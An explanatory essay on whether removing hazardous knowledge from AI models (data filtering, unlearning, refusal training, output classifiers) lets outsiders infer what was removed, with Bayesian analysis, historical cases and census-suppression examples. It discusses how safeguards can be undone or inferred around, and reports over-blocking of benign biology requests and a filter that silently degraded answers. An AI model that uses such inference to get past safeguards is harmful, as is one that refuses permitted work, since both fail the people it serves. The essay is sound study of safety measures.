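# Does removing dangerous knowledge from an AI model reveal what was removed?

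## How dangerous knowledge is kept out of AI models

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training to predict trillions of words from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Some of that text could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon, or attack the computers that run a power grid. Hazardous knowledge is information that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm, and the companies that build models take various steps to keep it out of the models' answers. "Removal" here loosely refers to any of these steps, whether they delete the knowledge from the model, prevent the model from learning it, or leave it in place and change only the answers.

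Removal also leaves traces. A model may answer well across most of biology but refuse, give vague answers or produce nonsense on one topic within it. An outsider who notices this could take it as a hint that the topic includes valuable knowledge. How useful the hint is depends on what each kind of removal does inside the model and which of its effects a user can see.

### Four kinds of removal

In data filtering, developers remove selected documents from the training data before training begins, so the model can't learn from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a filter for biology and published how it worked. A keyword search flagged documents containing two or more terms from a blocklist, and a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) then decided which of those to discard. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded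 every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The resulting models each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts). They did about as well on general knowledge as an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, and much worse on the targeted biology.

A model trained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge, but its answers seldom make the gap obvious. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical words and phrases from the training text, trained models on the rest, and asked the largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Some answers were irrelevant, others were circular, and a few were fluent but false, such as the claim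 that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". These models are small by 2026 standards, and a larger model trained on similarly filtered text would probably give false answers that are better written.

Unlearning starts from a finished model. Developers change it so that it no longer shows selected knowledge, and Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, add the other half of the aim: performance on everything unrelated must stay as it was. One much-used method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pursues both halves at once. When a model processes a passage, it turns the words into long lists of numbers inside its layers. RMU retrains the model to make the following sum as small as possible:

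total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss measures how far the model's internal numbers for a hazardous passage are from a random target, so reducing this loss scrambles those numbers. The retain loss measures how far the numbers for a harmless passage have moved from those in the original model. The developer sets α according to how much damage to ordinary knowledge they will tolerate.

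Unlearning can visibly break a model's output. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to force a 34-billion-parameter model to answer two test questions. They quickly succeeded with the original model, but after unlearning with an early form of the same method, it produced gibberish. Later experiments on altered models tested the separate question of whether unlearning deletes knowledge or only makes it hard to reach.

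Training a model to refuse changes how it responds but doesn't remove the knowledge. The developer gives the model examples of requests it should turn down, each paired with a suitable refusal, and relies on it to generalize to requests outside the examples. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company trained that model on demonstrations of correct refusals. The user sees a polite refusal or sometimes a partial answer, which is harder to recognise as a sign that something has been withheld. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports progress at "safely completing unsafe requests" as well as at avoiding needless refusals.

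Output filters act last, while someone is using the model. A separate classifier checks the request, the model's answer or both, and intervenes if the subject is prohibited. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with several of these classifiers. When one is triggered, the user gets a notice and an answer from a weaker model, a process that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a fallback. The filters don't remove the knowledge from the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two products have the same weights, and vetted partners get Mythos 5 without the relevant safeguards.

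A filter can act without notifying the user, and one of Fable 5's safeguards did so at launch. The blogger Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted a passage from the first version of the system card about measures that made the model less effective on requests about building frontier AI models. Anthropic soon changed this safeguard so that it, too, triggers a fallback to another model.

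Developers combine these measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes layers of trained refusals, classifiers around the model and after-the-fact detection of abuse. Filtering can also be combined with refusal training. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, the model that had never seen the medical words refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. A model filtered by removing whole medical documents did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A user therefore can't tell from a refusal whether the model holds the full answer or none of it.

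### Choosing what to lose and what to keep

Someone has to decide what to remove. In unlearning, researchers call the material they want a model to lose the "forget set" and the material they want it to keep the "retain set". Data filtering makes the same division between the documents discarded and the documents kept, and a classifier that blocks outputs divides users' conversations in a similar way.

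Deciding what to filter is hard because much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both good and bad ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that caught every question about toxins would also have caught questions from those scientists.

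Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels: general science, expert knowledge that borders on danger, and the hazards themselves. They targeted the middle level, reasoning that removing it would remove the hazards too, so their forget set for biology was a collection of published research papers. Much of what the model loses is therefore knowledge close to the hazards, which may make it harder to infer from the gaps in its knowledge where the hazards lie.

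The buffer in their experiment extended further than they wanted. The altered model kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. This was partly because the retain set consisted of general encyclopedia text, which did nothing to protect harmless knowledge close to the forget set. They used general text because retain material too close to the forget set risked teaching the lost knowledge back.

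Developers who filter training data make the same choice when they set the filter's threshold. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored each training document for harmfulness and discarded those above a threshold. At the setting they preferred, the model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from blind guessing, with no significant losses elsewhere. A lower threshold would remove more harmful material but also more useful material.

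There is some dispute about how much these safeguards limit a model's usefulness. The *Deep Ignorance* team wrote in EleutherAI's companion post of the same name that discarding about a tenth of the training data had done so little harm on most tests that filtering too little now seemed to them the more common worry. The evidence from Fable 5 suggests that blocking too much is also a problem. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked, deliberately including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely innocent. In August 2026 Anthropic redrew the boundary and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, so most of what Fable 5 had been withholding in biology evidently did not need to be withheld. The two cases don't quite conflict, since the first concerns ability lost on benchmarks and the second concerns blocked requests from real users.

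Even a well-chosen split between the forget set and the retain set may not keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Barez and colleagues point out that a model can combine harmless facts from the retain set into something harmful, so the forget set never contains everything a developer wants to remove.

### Testing for hazardous knowledge

To check whether removal has worked, a developer needs questions to ask the model. In early 2024 the existing tests were mostly private and narrow. Li and colleagues, a large group of academics and technical consultants, then released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, down from 4,157 in an earlier draft. Experts wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000.

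The benchmark is called a "proxy" because a public list of hazardous facts would itself be a hazard. Its questions stay at the middle level, near the dangerous material, so a low score suggests that a model lacks the more dangerous knowledge too. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Their two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. A high score is less informative, because a model may know the facts but be unable to use them.

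WMDP became the standard test of whether knowledge has been removed, but O'Brien and colleagues showed that a model can score 46% on the biology part just by always picking the longest answer. They made two replacements. One keeps only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. Instead, the researchers compare the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own.

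Unlearning researchers still use the original. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses it alongside MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether a model has lost text from the Harry Potter books and BBC News. Developers now test their strongest models on tasks closer to real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports human-run and automated evaluations in biology and chemistry. The company uses them to judge whether the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, or could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a new one.

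### What developers say they remove

Companies publish broad categories, and they disclose more about what they block than about what they filter. When OpenAI released a model with downloadable weights in 2025, it wrote that it had filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* has only the phrase "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and names no subjects. Anthropic's system cards of June and September 2026 are no more specific. Anthropic's researchers named the subjects of their 2025 experiment (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), but they were not describing a product.

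O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025 and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, or how much. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune that companies keep quiet for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns. If Biderman is right, the secrecy isn't meant to hide where the dangerous knowledge lies, though it may have that effect.

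Makers of biological models, which work on genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, are more exact. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, including humans), and ESM3-open's training data excludes a large set of viral proteins.

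Anthropic lists four subjects that Fable 5's new classifiers block: cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers; and work that would speed up frontier AI development. In August it named virology, toxicology and molecular design as areas where requests still went to a weaker model, and in September it kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. OpenAI names cyber abuse as a guarded category for Astra. In *ChatGPT agent*, a 2025 safety document, OpenAI said it was treating that product as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turning on the matching safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, early data showed that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a fallback. Users who do meet a block are notified, so there would be little point in keeping the categories secret, but nobody is notified when a document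 is missing from the training data.

### Who is looking

An outsider's access determines what they can learn beyond the published categories. Most people see only the text that a company's product returns when they type a question, which may be an answer, a refusal or a fallback. Programmers may also get the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. Neither group can look inside the model, and the company can watch what they ask and change the filters at any time.

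Someone who has the weights is in a much stronger position. Anyone can download an open-weight model, study its internals and retrain it, and the developer can't recall the copies. Whoever runs the model can also leave off the filters around it, so the only remaining protection is removal that shaped the weights themselves. Among methods that do this, data filtering has proved harder to undo than the alternatives.

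An observer who has versions of a model from before and after removal can compare the two. Such comparisons are common in research. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, published filtered and unfiltered models side by side so that others could study the difference. Commercial models allow a weaker comparison, in which a vetted customer with access to both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cannot inspect the weights but can ask both models the same question. Li and colleagues recommended this kind of arrangement in 2024, with an unlearned model for the public and the unrestricted one for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

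These observers don't need to question a model to learn that Anthropic blocks virology, because Anthropic has announced it. But they might still learn which part of a field the developer singled out, and perhaps which facts. Could that help someone find the facts themselves, even if the developer succeeded in removing them from the model?

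## When a missing answer is evidence

The worry that removal gives something away can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Removal leaves a mark that an outsider can detect, such as a refusal or an oddly poor answer.
2. The outsider can tie the mark to a particular subject.
3. The outsider did not already know that the subject was dangerous.
4. Knowing the subject helps the outsider recover the content that the developer removed.

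If all four are true of the same person, a developer who removes hazardous knowledge also helps that person find it. This condition is stricter than it looks. A virologist could easily spot a gap in a model's knowledge of virology but would learn little from it, because virologists already know where the dangers in their field lie. Someone with no training could learn more from the gap but would probably never notice it.

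Whether a user can tell that something was removed depends on the kind of removal. Claude Fable 5 notifies the user when it hands a question to a weaker model. A model trained on filtered data may instead give a fluent wrong answer, and a user who doesn't know the right answer won't notice that it's wrong.

### Content and target

An outsider who can establish only the first premise has learned only that someone altered the model. This is seldom news, since the large developers say openly that they filter and block. Target leakage is more serious because the outsider can tell which information the developer chose to remove. Content leakage means the outsider can still obtain that information.

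Either kind of leakage can happen without the other. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for a hazardous procedure, but the training generalizes badly and the model describes the procedure to someone who asks about a related topic. That person gets the content with no sign that anyone meant to withhold it. Suppose another developer filters the training data so thoroughly that the model knows nothing of the procedure, and it gives wrong answers only in that area of chemistry. Someone who notices the pattern could infer what was removed, even though the model can't provide it.

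Benchmarks such as WMDP measure content leakage. But if a model scores near chance on the benchmark and does well on every neighbouring subject, an outsider could infer what was removed from the low score. A developer can therefore remove the knowledge successfully, as measured by the benchmark, and still have a target leakage problem.

### Attention as a hazard

The idea that pointing at a danger can be dangerous predates large language models. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared person needs. An attention hazard comes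 from drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data, even ones that are already "known".

Content leakage is a data hazard or an idea hazard, and target leakage is mainly an attention hazard. Bostrom takes attention hazards seriously because there are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search for the one most likely to work. Pointing to a few potent options shortens that search. If defenders concentrate on viral attacks, for example, an adversary may conclude that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemical weapons. The better the defenders are at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their choices are to the adversary. Likewise, a forget set would be a better guide to danger if experts chose it carefully.

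Bostrom adds that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire", because an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

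*Spycatcher* is weak support for the worry about AI models. The ban drew attention to a book that readers could identify and buy, so they needed no help to recover its content. Such stories are also a biased sample, because nobody can cite the suppressions that worked well enough to escape notice. Bostrom was cataloguing hazards and said he would not try to determine how common or serious they are.

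His definition makes the third premise more precise. If attention can do harm even when the facts are in print, then "already known" has to mean that this particular outsider already knew the subject was dangerous, not just that the facts were published somewhere.

### What a gap is worth

How much an observer should infer from a gap depends on how often gaps appear where nobody is hiding anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Write D for "the topic is dangerous", H for "the topic is harmless" and G for "the observer finds a gap". Then:

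P(D given G) = P(G given D) × P(D) / [P(G given D) × P(D) + P(G given H) × P(H)]

The top line is the probability that a topic is dangerous and has a gap. The bottom line is the probability that a topic has a gap for any reason.

In a hypothetical field of 100,000 topics, 100 are dangerous. The model has gaps on 90% of the dangerous topics and 1% of the harmless ones. An observer who checks every topic will find 90 gaps on dangerous topics and 999 on harmless ones, so a topic with a gap has about an 8% chance (90 in 1,089) of being dangerous.

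More than nine in ten gaps are therefore false alarms. But the observer started with a 0.1% chance that any given topic was dangerous, and a gap raises that chance about eighty-fold. The gaps narrow the list from 100,000 candidates to 1,089, which include 90 of the 100 dangerous topics. Whether that is useful depends on how hard it is to check each candidate, which is discussed under the fourth premise.

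If gaps instead appear on 10% of harmless topics, they produce 9,990 false alarms and the same 90 true ones, so the chance that a gap marks a dangerous topic falls to about 0.9%. Removing dangerous knowledge more thoroughly has much less effect. If the developer in the first case had left gaps on every dangerous topic instead of 90% of them, the chance would have risen only from about 8% to about 9%.

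| Gaps on dangerous topics | Gaps on harmless topics | Total gaps among 100,000 topics | Chance that a gap is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,099 | 9.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 10,080 | 0.9% |

Real models have many harmless gaps, because they don't know obscure subjects and they refuse some innocent requests. Anthropic's 85% cut in Fable 5's biology fallbacks allows a rough comparison with the invented figures. Only about 15% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic still wanted to block, and some of those were presumably innocent too. This is a share of requests, not topics, and people ask about some topics far more than others, but it suggests that a single biology fallback at launch was poor evidence of danger.

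The example also assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across the field. In practice, many cluster around the target, like the introductory virology that Li and colleagues' model lost. This makes the exact target harder to identify, but its general subject is still easy to identify.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

The best-known case of someone correctly inferring secret research from missing publications comes from nuclear physics. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Flyorov joined the army and trained to service aircraft. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* reports that he followed uranium research in his spare moments and noticed that foreign publications no longer carried articles on it. He concluded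 that other countries had classified the work and were trying to build an atomic bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

Flyorov was right. A review in *Inference* (2021) of another history of nuclear secrecy describes one example of what was missing. After researchers in California discovered plutonium in December 1940, they sent two letters to the journal *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war.

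The first two premises hold here because Flyorov knew what the journals used to contain. Nuclear research in the Soviet Union had stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work, but the same innocent explanation fitted the gap in American journals badly. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history from the institute where Flyorov had worked, dates the disappearance of open uranium papers to the middle of 1940, well over a year before the United States entered the war.

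The third premise is only partly true. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that physicists in several countries already had a bomb in mind in 1939. Flyorov could have known that fission might be dangerous without the gap, but the gap gave him evidence that capable people abroad thought a bomb feasible enough to hide their work on it. This is close to Bostrom's idea hazard, since he notes that merely learning that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it.

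The fourth premise is the weakest here, because Flyorov learned nothing from the missing papers about how to build a bomb. In 1941 two of his Soviet colleagues, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had already estimated how much uranium an explosion would need. According to Holloway, they relied heavily on a paper that the physicist Rudolf Peierls had published in 1940, and Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. So for estimating the amount of uranium, Peierls's paper was more useful than the later absence of papers.

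Spies supplied much of the rest. The Maud report, in which British physicists concluded that a bomb was possible, reached Moscow in October 1941, about six months before Flyorov's letter to Stalin. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected disinformation. Stalin ordered a project on 28 September 1942, after more intelligence arrived about German work, and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima. By then the spy Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb.

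It isn't clear how much Flyorov's inference contributed to the decision to start the Soviet bomb project. Sergei Kaftanov, the Soviet official responsible for wartime science, later recalled the letters as an essential factor. He was a receptive reader, having once visited the Berlin laboratory where Otto Hahn discovered fission. But his recollection appeared in print in 1985, more than forty years after the events. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is uncertain whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him, and Dyakov and Gurevich say the fate of the original letters to the government is still unknown. One historian has published a study of distorted versions of the letters. Kaftanov's recollection is therefore weak evidence that a gap in the journals started the project, though there is much better evidence that Flyorov identified the secret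 subject.

### Blurred bases on satellite maps

In the satellite case the gap was far more precise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities* (2018) reports the researcher Matt Korda's finding that Yandex Maps, a Russian service, had blurred selected sites in Israel and Turkey. Korda thought Yandex had almost certainly done this at the two governments' request. He listed more than 300 blurred sites, from airfields and ports to small, nondescript buildings within city blocks.

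C4ISRNET's *Blurry satellite photos of military bases reveal more than they hide* (2018) reports that the blurring matched "the exact footprint of a barracks, or an airfield". Anyone who found a blurred patch therefore had the site's location and outline. Google Earth showed the same places unblurred, though at a reduced resolution, and Korda could match one map to the other. Trajectory Magazine's *When Selective Blurring Backfires* similarly describes analysts checking the blurred patches against unedited images.

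It is hard to imagine a case that fits the first two premises better. Each blur was obvious against its sharp surroundings, and its edges matched those of the secret site. False alarms were probably rare too, because blurring individual buildings takes time and a map company has little reason to do it needlessly. Still, Korda's list includes some "random buildings", and a blur doesn't show what a building is for. He also wrote that the blurring had revealed every significant military facility in both countries. A list of blurred sites can't establish that, since it would miss any facility that the two governments had left visible.

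The third premise holds better for some sites than for others. Incirlik Air Base in Turkey, which is on the list, was already famous. Korda had previously located four Israeli missile batteries on the list from radar interference, so the blurring confirmed a strong suspicion. An outsider stood to learn most from the blurring of the nondescript buildings.

How much a gap reveals also depends on who notices it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Excessive Military Secrecy On Google Earth* argues that censoring free maps does little for national security, because other countries have their own satellites with clear views of every such site. Foreign governments therefore probably learned less from the censorship than hobbyists did. They may still have learned something, because a government with a clear picture of a whole city has to work out which office building deserves a closer look,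 and the censorship could point to it.

The fourth premise holds more firmly here than in Flyorov's case, but for a reason that may not apply to AI models. Anyone could consult a second map and find the right place on it using only coordinates. An observer who knew the target could therefore get the content with almost no further effort, whereas a physicist in 1942 who knew the target still had almost all of the work to do.

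Korda calls the episode an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws more attention to it. The singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer in 2003 over a picture of her house. The picture had only six views online before the lawsuit, two of them by her lawyers, and more than 420,000 a month later. But her case is more like *Spycatcher* than the blurring on Yandex, because the publicity sent people to a picture they could already open, while the blurring helped them work out where to look.

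### Categories that everyone knows

Some restrictions reveal very little. France asked Google to obscure its prisons after a prisoner escaped by helicopter, but people already know that prisons are sensitive. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let a government commission control "restricted data" about nuclear energy and weapons, a category that *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes as new and sweeping. After that, a reader who found a blank page in a report on bomb design would have had no reason to be surprised.

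Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose an observer is already 95% sure that a topic is dangerous, then finds a gap of the more informative kind in the invented example, which is ninety times as common on dangerous topics as on harmless ones. Their confidence rises only to about 99.9%, which probably doesn't change what they do.

Target leakage can still happen when the category of removed knowledge is announced, because the gaps can reveal specific items within it. For example, a Dutch law requires companies to blur satellite images of military and royal facilities. The law is public but doesn't include a map of the facilities, so a blurred patch in an otherwise sharp image helps people locate them.

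A restriction reveals less when it covers everything in a category equally. For years, a US law kept American companies from publishing detailed satellite images of Israel, so all of downtown Jerusalem looked blurrier on the usual maps than downtown Toronto, and the blur didn't single out any building. By Bayes' rule, if a gap is equally likely on dangerous and harmless topics, finding one doesn't change an observer's estimate of whether the topic is dangerous.

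At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions, so a fallback revealed only that the user had asked about biology, which the user already knew. The blocked area has been smaller since August, which is better for biologists but in principle makes its boundary more informative. Anthropic has named virology among the areas still blocked, so a fallback on an ordinary virology question reveals little beyond the announcement. A model would reveal more if it answered virology questions well except in one sharply defined part of the field.

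## Why blank cells in census tables give information away

Statistical agencies have withheld small, specific pieces of information from otherwise complete publications for more than half a century. When an agency leaves a number out of a table, the blank has a row and column label, so any reader can see that a number is missing and what it describes. The first two premises of the worry about AI models therefore hold automatically for these tables. Statisticians have closely studied the remaining question of how much a reader can work out about the missing number.

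### Finding a number by subtraction

Agencies worry most about numbers that describe very few people. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, a guide for US agencies revised in 2004, gives an example in its primer chapter, *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*. A table counts social security recipients by county and size of benefit. One county has only two recipients, and both get $40 to $59 a month. Anyone who knows that a neighbour in that county gets benefits can tell roughly how much, even though the table names nobody.

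The usual safeguard is a threshold rule, which treats any count below a chosen minimum as sensitive. A common minimum is three, because in a group of two, each person can use a published average to work out the other's value. If a block has two residents with an average age of 35, the resident who is 40 can work out that the other is 30. Leaving a sensitive number blank is called cell suppression.

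A threshold can miss some disclosures. Another county in the benefits table has 16 recipients, seven in one column and nine in the next, so neither count is small. But the table shows that all 16 receive between $40 and $79, which breaks the Social Security Administration's rule against revealing anyone's benefit to within $50.

A single blank is also easy to fill in if the agency publishes the totals. The primer reprints a table from a 1997 survey of American housing in which 5.3 million homes have between 2,400 and 2,999 square feet of heated space. The table divides them into four income groups and gives figures of 0.3, 1.4 and 3.4 million for three of them. The fourth is marked "Q", but subtraction gives 0.2 million. The agency doesn't mind, because it uses Q when the survey reached too few homes to give a reliable figure, not when it wants to keep the figure secret.

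When the number is meant to be secret, subtraction is a serious problem. Suppose an agency publishes this invented table of workers in four districts, with a threshold of three:

| District | Farming | Fishing | Mining | Teaching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 14 | – | 9 | 11 | 36 |
| East | 8 | 17 | 12 | 6 | 43 |
| South | 21 | 10 | 7 | 15 | 53 |
| West | 5 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 38 |
| Total | 48 | 42 | 44 | 36 | 170 |

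The number of people who fish in North is 36 − 14 − 9 − 11 = 2. To prevent this, the agency has to blank some harmless numbers as well, which is called complementary suppression. At least two blanks are needed in every affected row and column, since a lone blank can always be found by subtraction. But two are not always enough. Here is the same table with nine of its sixteen counts missing:

| District | Farming | Fishing | Mining | Teaching | Total |
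|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | – | – | – | 11 | 36 |
| East | – | 17 | – | 6 | 43 |
| South | 21 | – | 7 | – | 53 |
| West | 5 | – | 16 | – | 38 |
| Total | 48 | 42 | 44 | 36 | 170 |

Every row and column now has at least two blanks, but a reader can still recover the secret number exactly. North and East together have 48 − 21 − 5 = 22 farmers and 44 − 7 − 16 = 21 miners, or 43 people in all. East has 43 − 17 − 6 = 20 of those farmers and miners, so North has the other 23. North's three blanks add up to 36 − 11 = 25, so 25 − 23 = 2 people in North fish.

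Four blanks in the right places hide the counts better than these nine. If the agency blanks only fishing and mining in North and East, a reader can work out that North's two missing numbers add up to 11, but not what each number is. If North's fishing count were one higher, every total would still be correct with North's mining count and East's fishing count each one lower and East's mining count one higher. North's fishing count could therefore be anything from 0 to 11.

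Before publishing their tables, agencies check them by calculating such ranges. According to the working paper's chapter *Methods for Tabular Data*, the US Census Bureau and Statistics Canada have had software for this since the mid-1970s. The software treats the table as a set of equations, with the blanks as unknowns, and finds the largest and smallest value each blank could take. If these limits are equal, the table reveals the exact number. The agency also rejects a pattern of blanks if the limits are too close together or if either is too close to the true value.

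Finding a good pattern of blanks is much harder than checking one. A large economic census has many linked tables, and a number that is blank in one may be recoverable from another. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* describes the task as finding the extra blanks that protect the sensitive numbers while losing the least information. Statisticians still work on this problem, and the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025) compares the algorithms that one widely used program offers for choosing the extra blanks.

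The agency deliberately blanks extra cells that aren't sensitive, so any one blank is weaker evidence that a number is sensitive. But a reader who knows the threshold can sometimes tell which blanks are extra. In the four-blank version of the table, East's fishing count must be at least 8 and its mining count at least 10, so neither is below three. The sensitive number must therefore be one of the two in North. North's fishing count is 0, 1 or 2 if it is the sensitive number, and 9, 10 or 11 if the mining count is. Knowing why the agency left blanks cuts the possible values for North's fishing count from twelve to six, without any new figures.

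### From blank tables to swapped households

In the 1970 and 1980 population censuses, the US Census Bureau suppressed whole tables as well as single numbers. According to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*, a guide for people who use census data, the Bureau did not publish certain tables for areas with too few people or households. This protected the residents of sparsely populated places, but it also meant that less information was published about those places.

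In 1990 the Bureau changed to swapping. It picked certain households and exchanged the geographic identifiers on their records with those of similar households nearby, then produced its tables from the altered records. It most wanted to protect households that stood out from their neighbours. It used swapping again in 2000 and 2010, along with broader age groups and limits on detail. In 2010 it also used partly artificial records for people in "group quarters", such as prisons and student residences.

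Swapping had practical advantages over suppression. The tables had no blank cells, and nobody had to decide which extra cells to blank. Swapping two households within the same county left every county-wide figure correct. The errors appeared in the figures for smaller areas, where a single household matters most.

The Liberty Island case shows how large such an error could be. A white husband and wife lived on the island, in New York Harbor, and in the 2010 data the Bureau swapped their record with an Asian household's. A reader of the published table had no reason to suspect that anything was missing, much as a user of a model trained on filtered data may accept a fluent wrong answer. But anyone who knew the couple could see that the figures were wrong.

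Swapping had a less visible weakness because it did not protect records the Bureau left unswapped. It also was not designed to stop someone from combining many tables to work out the records behind them. The Bureau concluded that the 2010 tables were open to this kind of reconstruction, and for 2020 it replaced swapping with random noise.

Suppression remained in use for business statistics. One company's sales can be far larger than its neighbours', so a table of sales by county and industry may expose that company even when several firms contribute to the figure. According to the working paper, suppression is the most widely used method for such tables, and the Census Bureau's suppression programs have mainly handled business surveys.

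### Seven people on one block

An example that Census Bureau staff helped to publish in 2019 shows how little protection a blank may give. It concerns a fictional block with seven residents. The fictional agency records each person's age, sex, race (Black or white) and marital status. It keeps these records secret but publishes summary figures:

| Group | Count | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
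| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

Seven more rows are blank because a "rule of three" forbids statistics based on one or two people. They cover single adults, Black males, white males, white females, children under 5, children under 18, and people aged 64 or over.

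A reader who knows the rule can use a blank to narrow down the hidden count. The block could have had anywhere from 0 to 7 single adults, but if the agency blanked the row because the count was small, there were 0, 1 or 2. If it was a complementary blank, the count could be higher.

The published rows reveal much more. By the example's count, there are 317,750 possible combinations of ages for the three males if nobody is older than 125. Their mean age of 44 means that the ages add up to 132, and their median age of 30 is the middle one. The youngest and oldest ages must therefore add up to 102, and the youngest can't be over 30. Counting from age 1, that leaves 30 combinations.

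The other rows settle which of the 30 is right, and the whole block can be solved with pencil and paper:

1. Four residents are Black and three of those are female, so there is one Black male. The ages of the Black residents add up to 4 × 48.5 = 194 and those of the Black females to 110, so he is 84.
2. Four residents are female and three of those are Black, so there is one white female. The females' ages add up to 134, so she is 24.
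3. The other two males are white, and their ages add up to 132 − 84 = 48. The older of them has to be the middle male, who is 30, so the younger is 18.
4. The middle Black female is 36, and the other two have ages that add up to 74. The median age of the four Black residents is 51, which is halfway between 36 and 66. The other two are therefore 66 and 8.
5. All seven ages add up to 266, and those of the four married adults to 216, so the three unmarried residents' ages add up to 50. The 8-year-old is too young to marry. The only two others whose ages add up to the remaining 42 are the 18-year-old and the 24-year-old.

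These steps recover every fact about every resident without using the hint that a blank means 0, 1 or 2. In the published example, a general-purpose solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions all at once, found the same answer in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop. It also confirmed that no other set of seven people fits.

The fictional agency had supposedly applied complementary suppression already, but it was not enough, since the first two steps are simple subtraction. The obvious row to blank next is the one for Black females, since the other three combinations of race and sex are already blank. With that row gone, two sets of people fit the remaining figures:

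| True residents | The other possibility |
|---|---|
| Black female, 8, single | Black female, 2, single |
| White male, 18, single | White male, 12, single |
| White female, 24, single | White female, 24, married |
| White male, 30, married | Black male, 30, married |
| Black female, 36, married | White female, 36, single |
| Black female, 66, married | Black female, 72, married |
| Black male, 84, married | Black male, 90, married |

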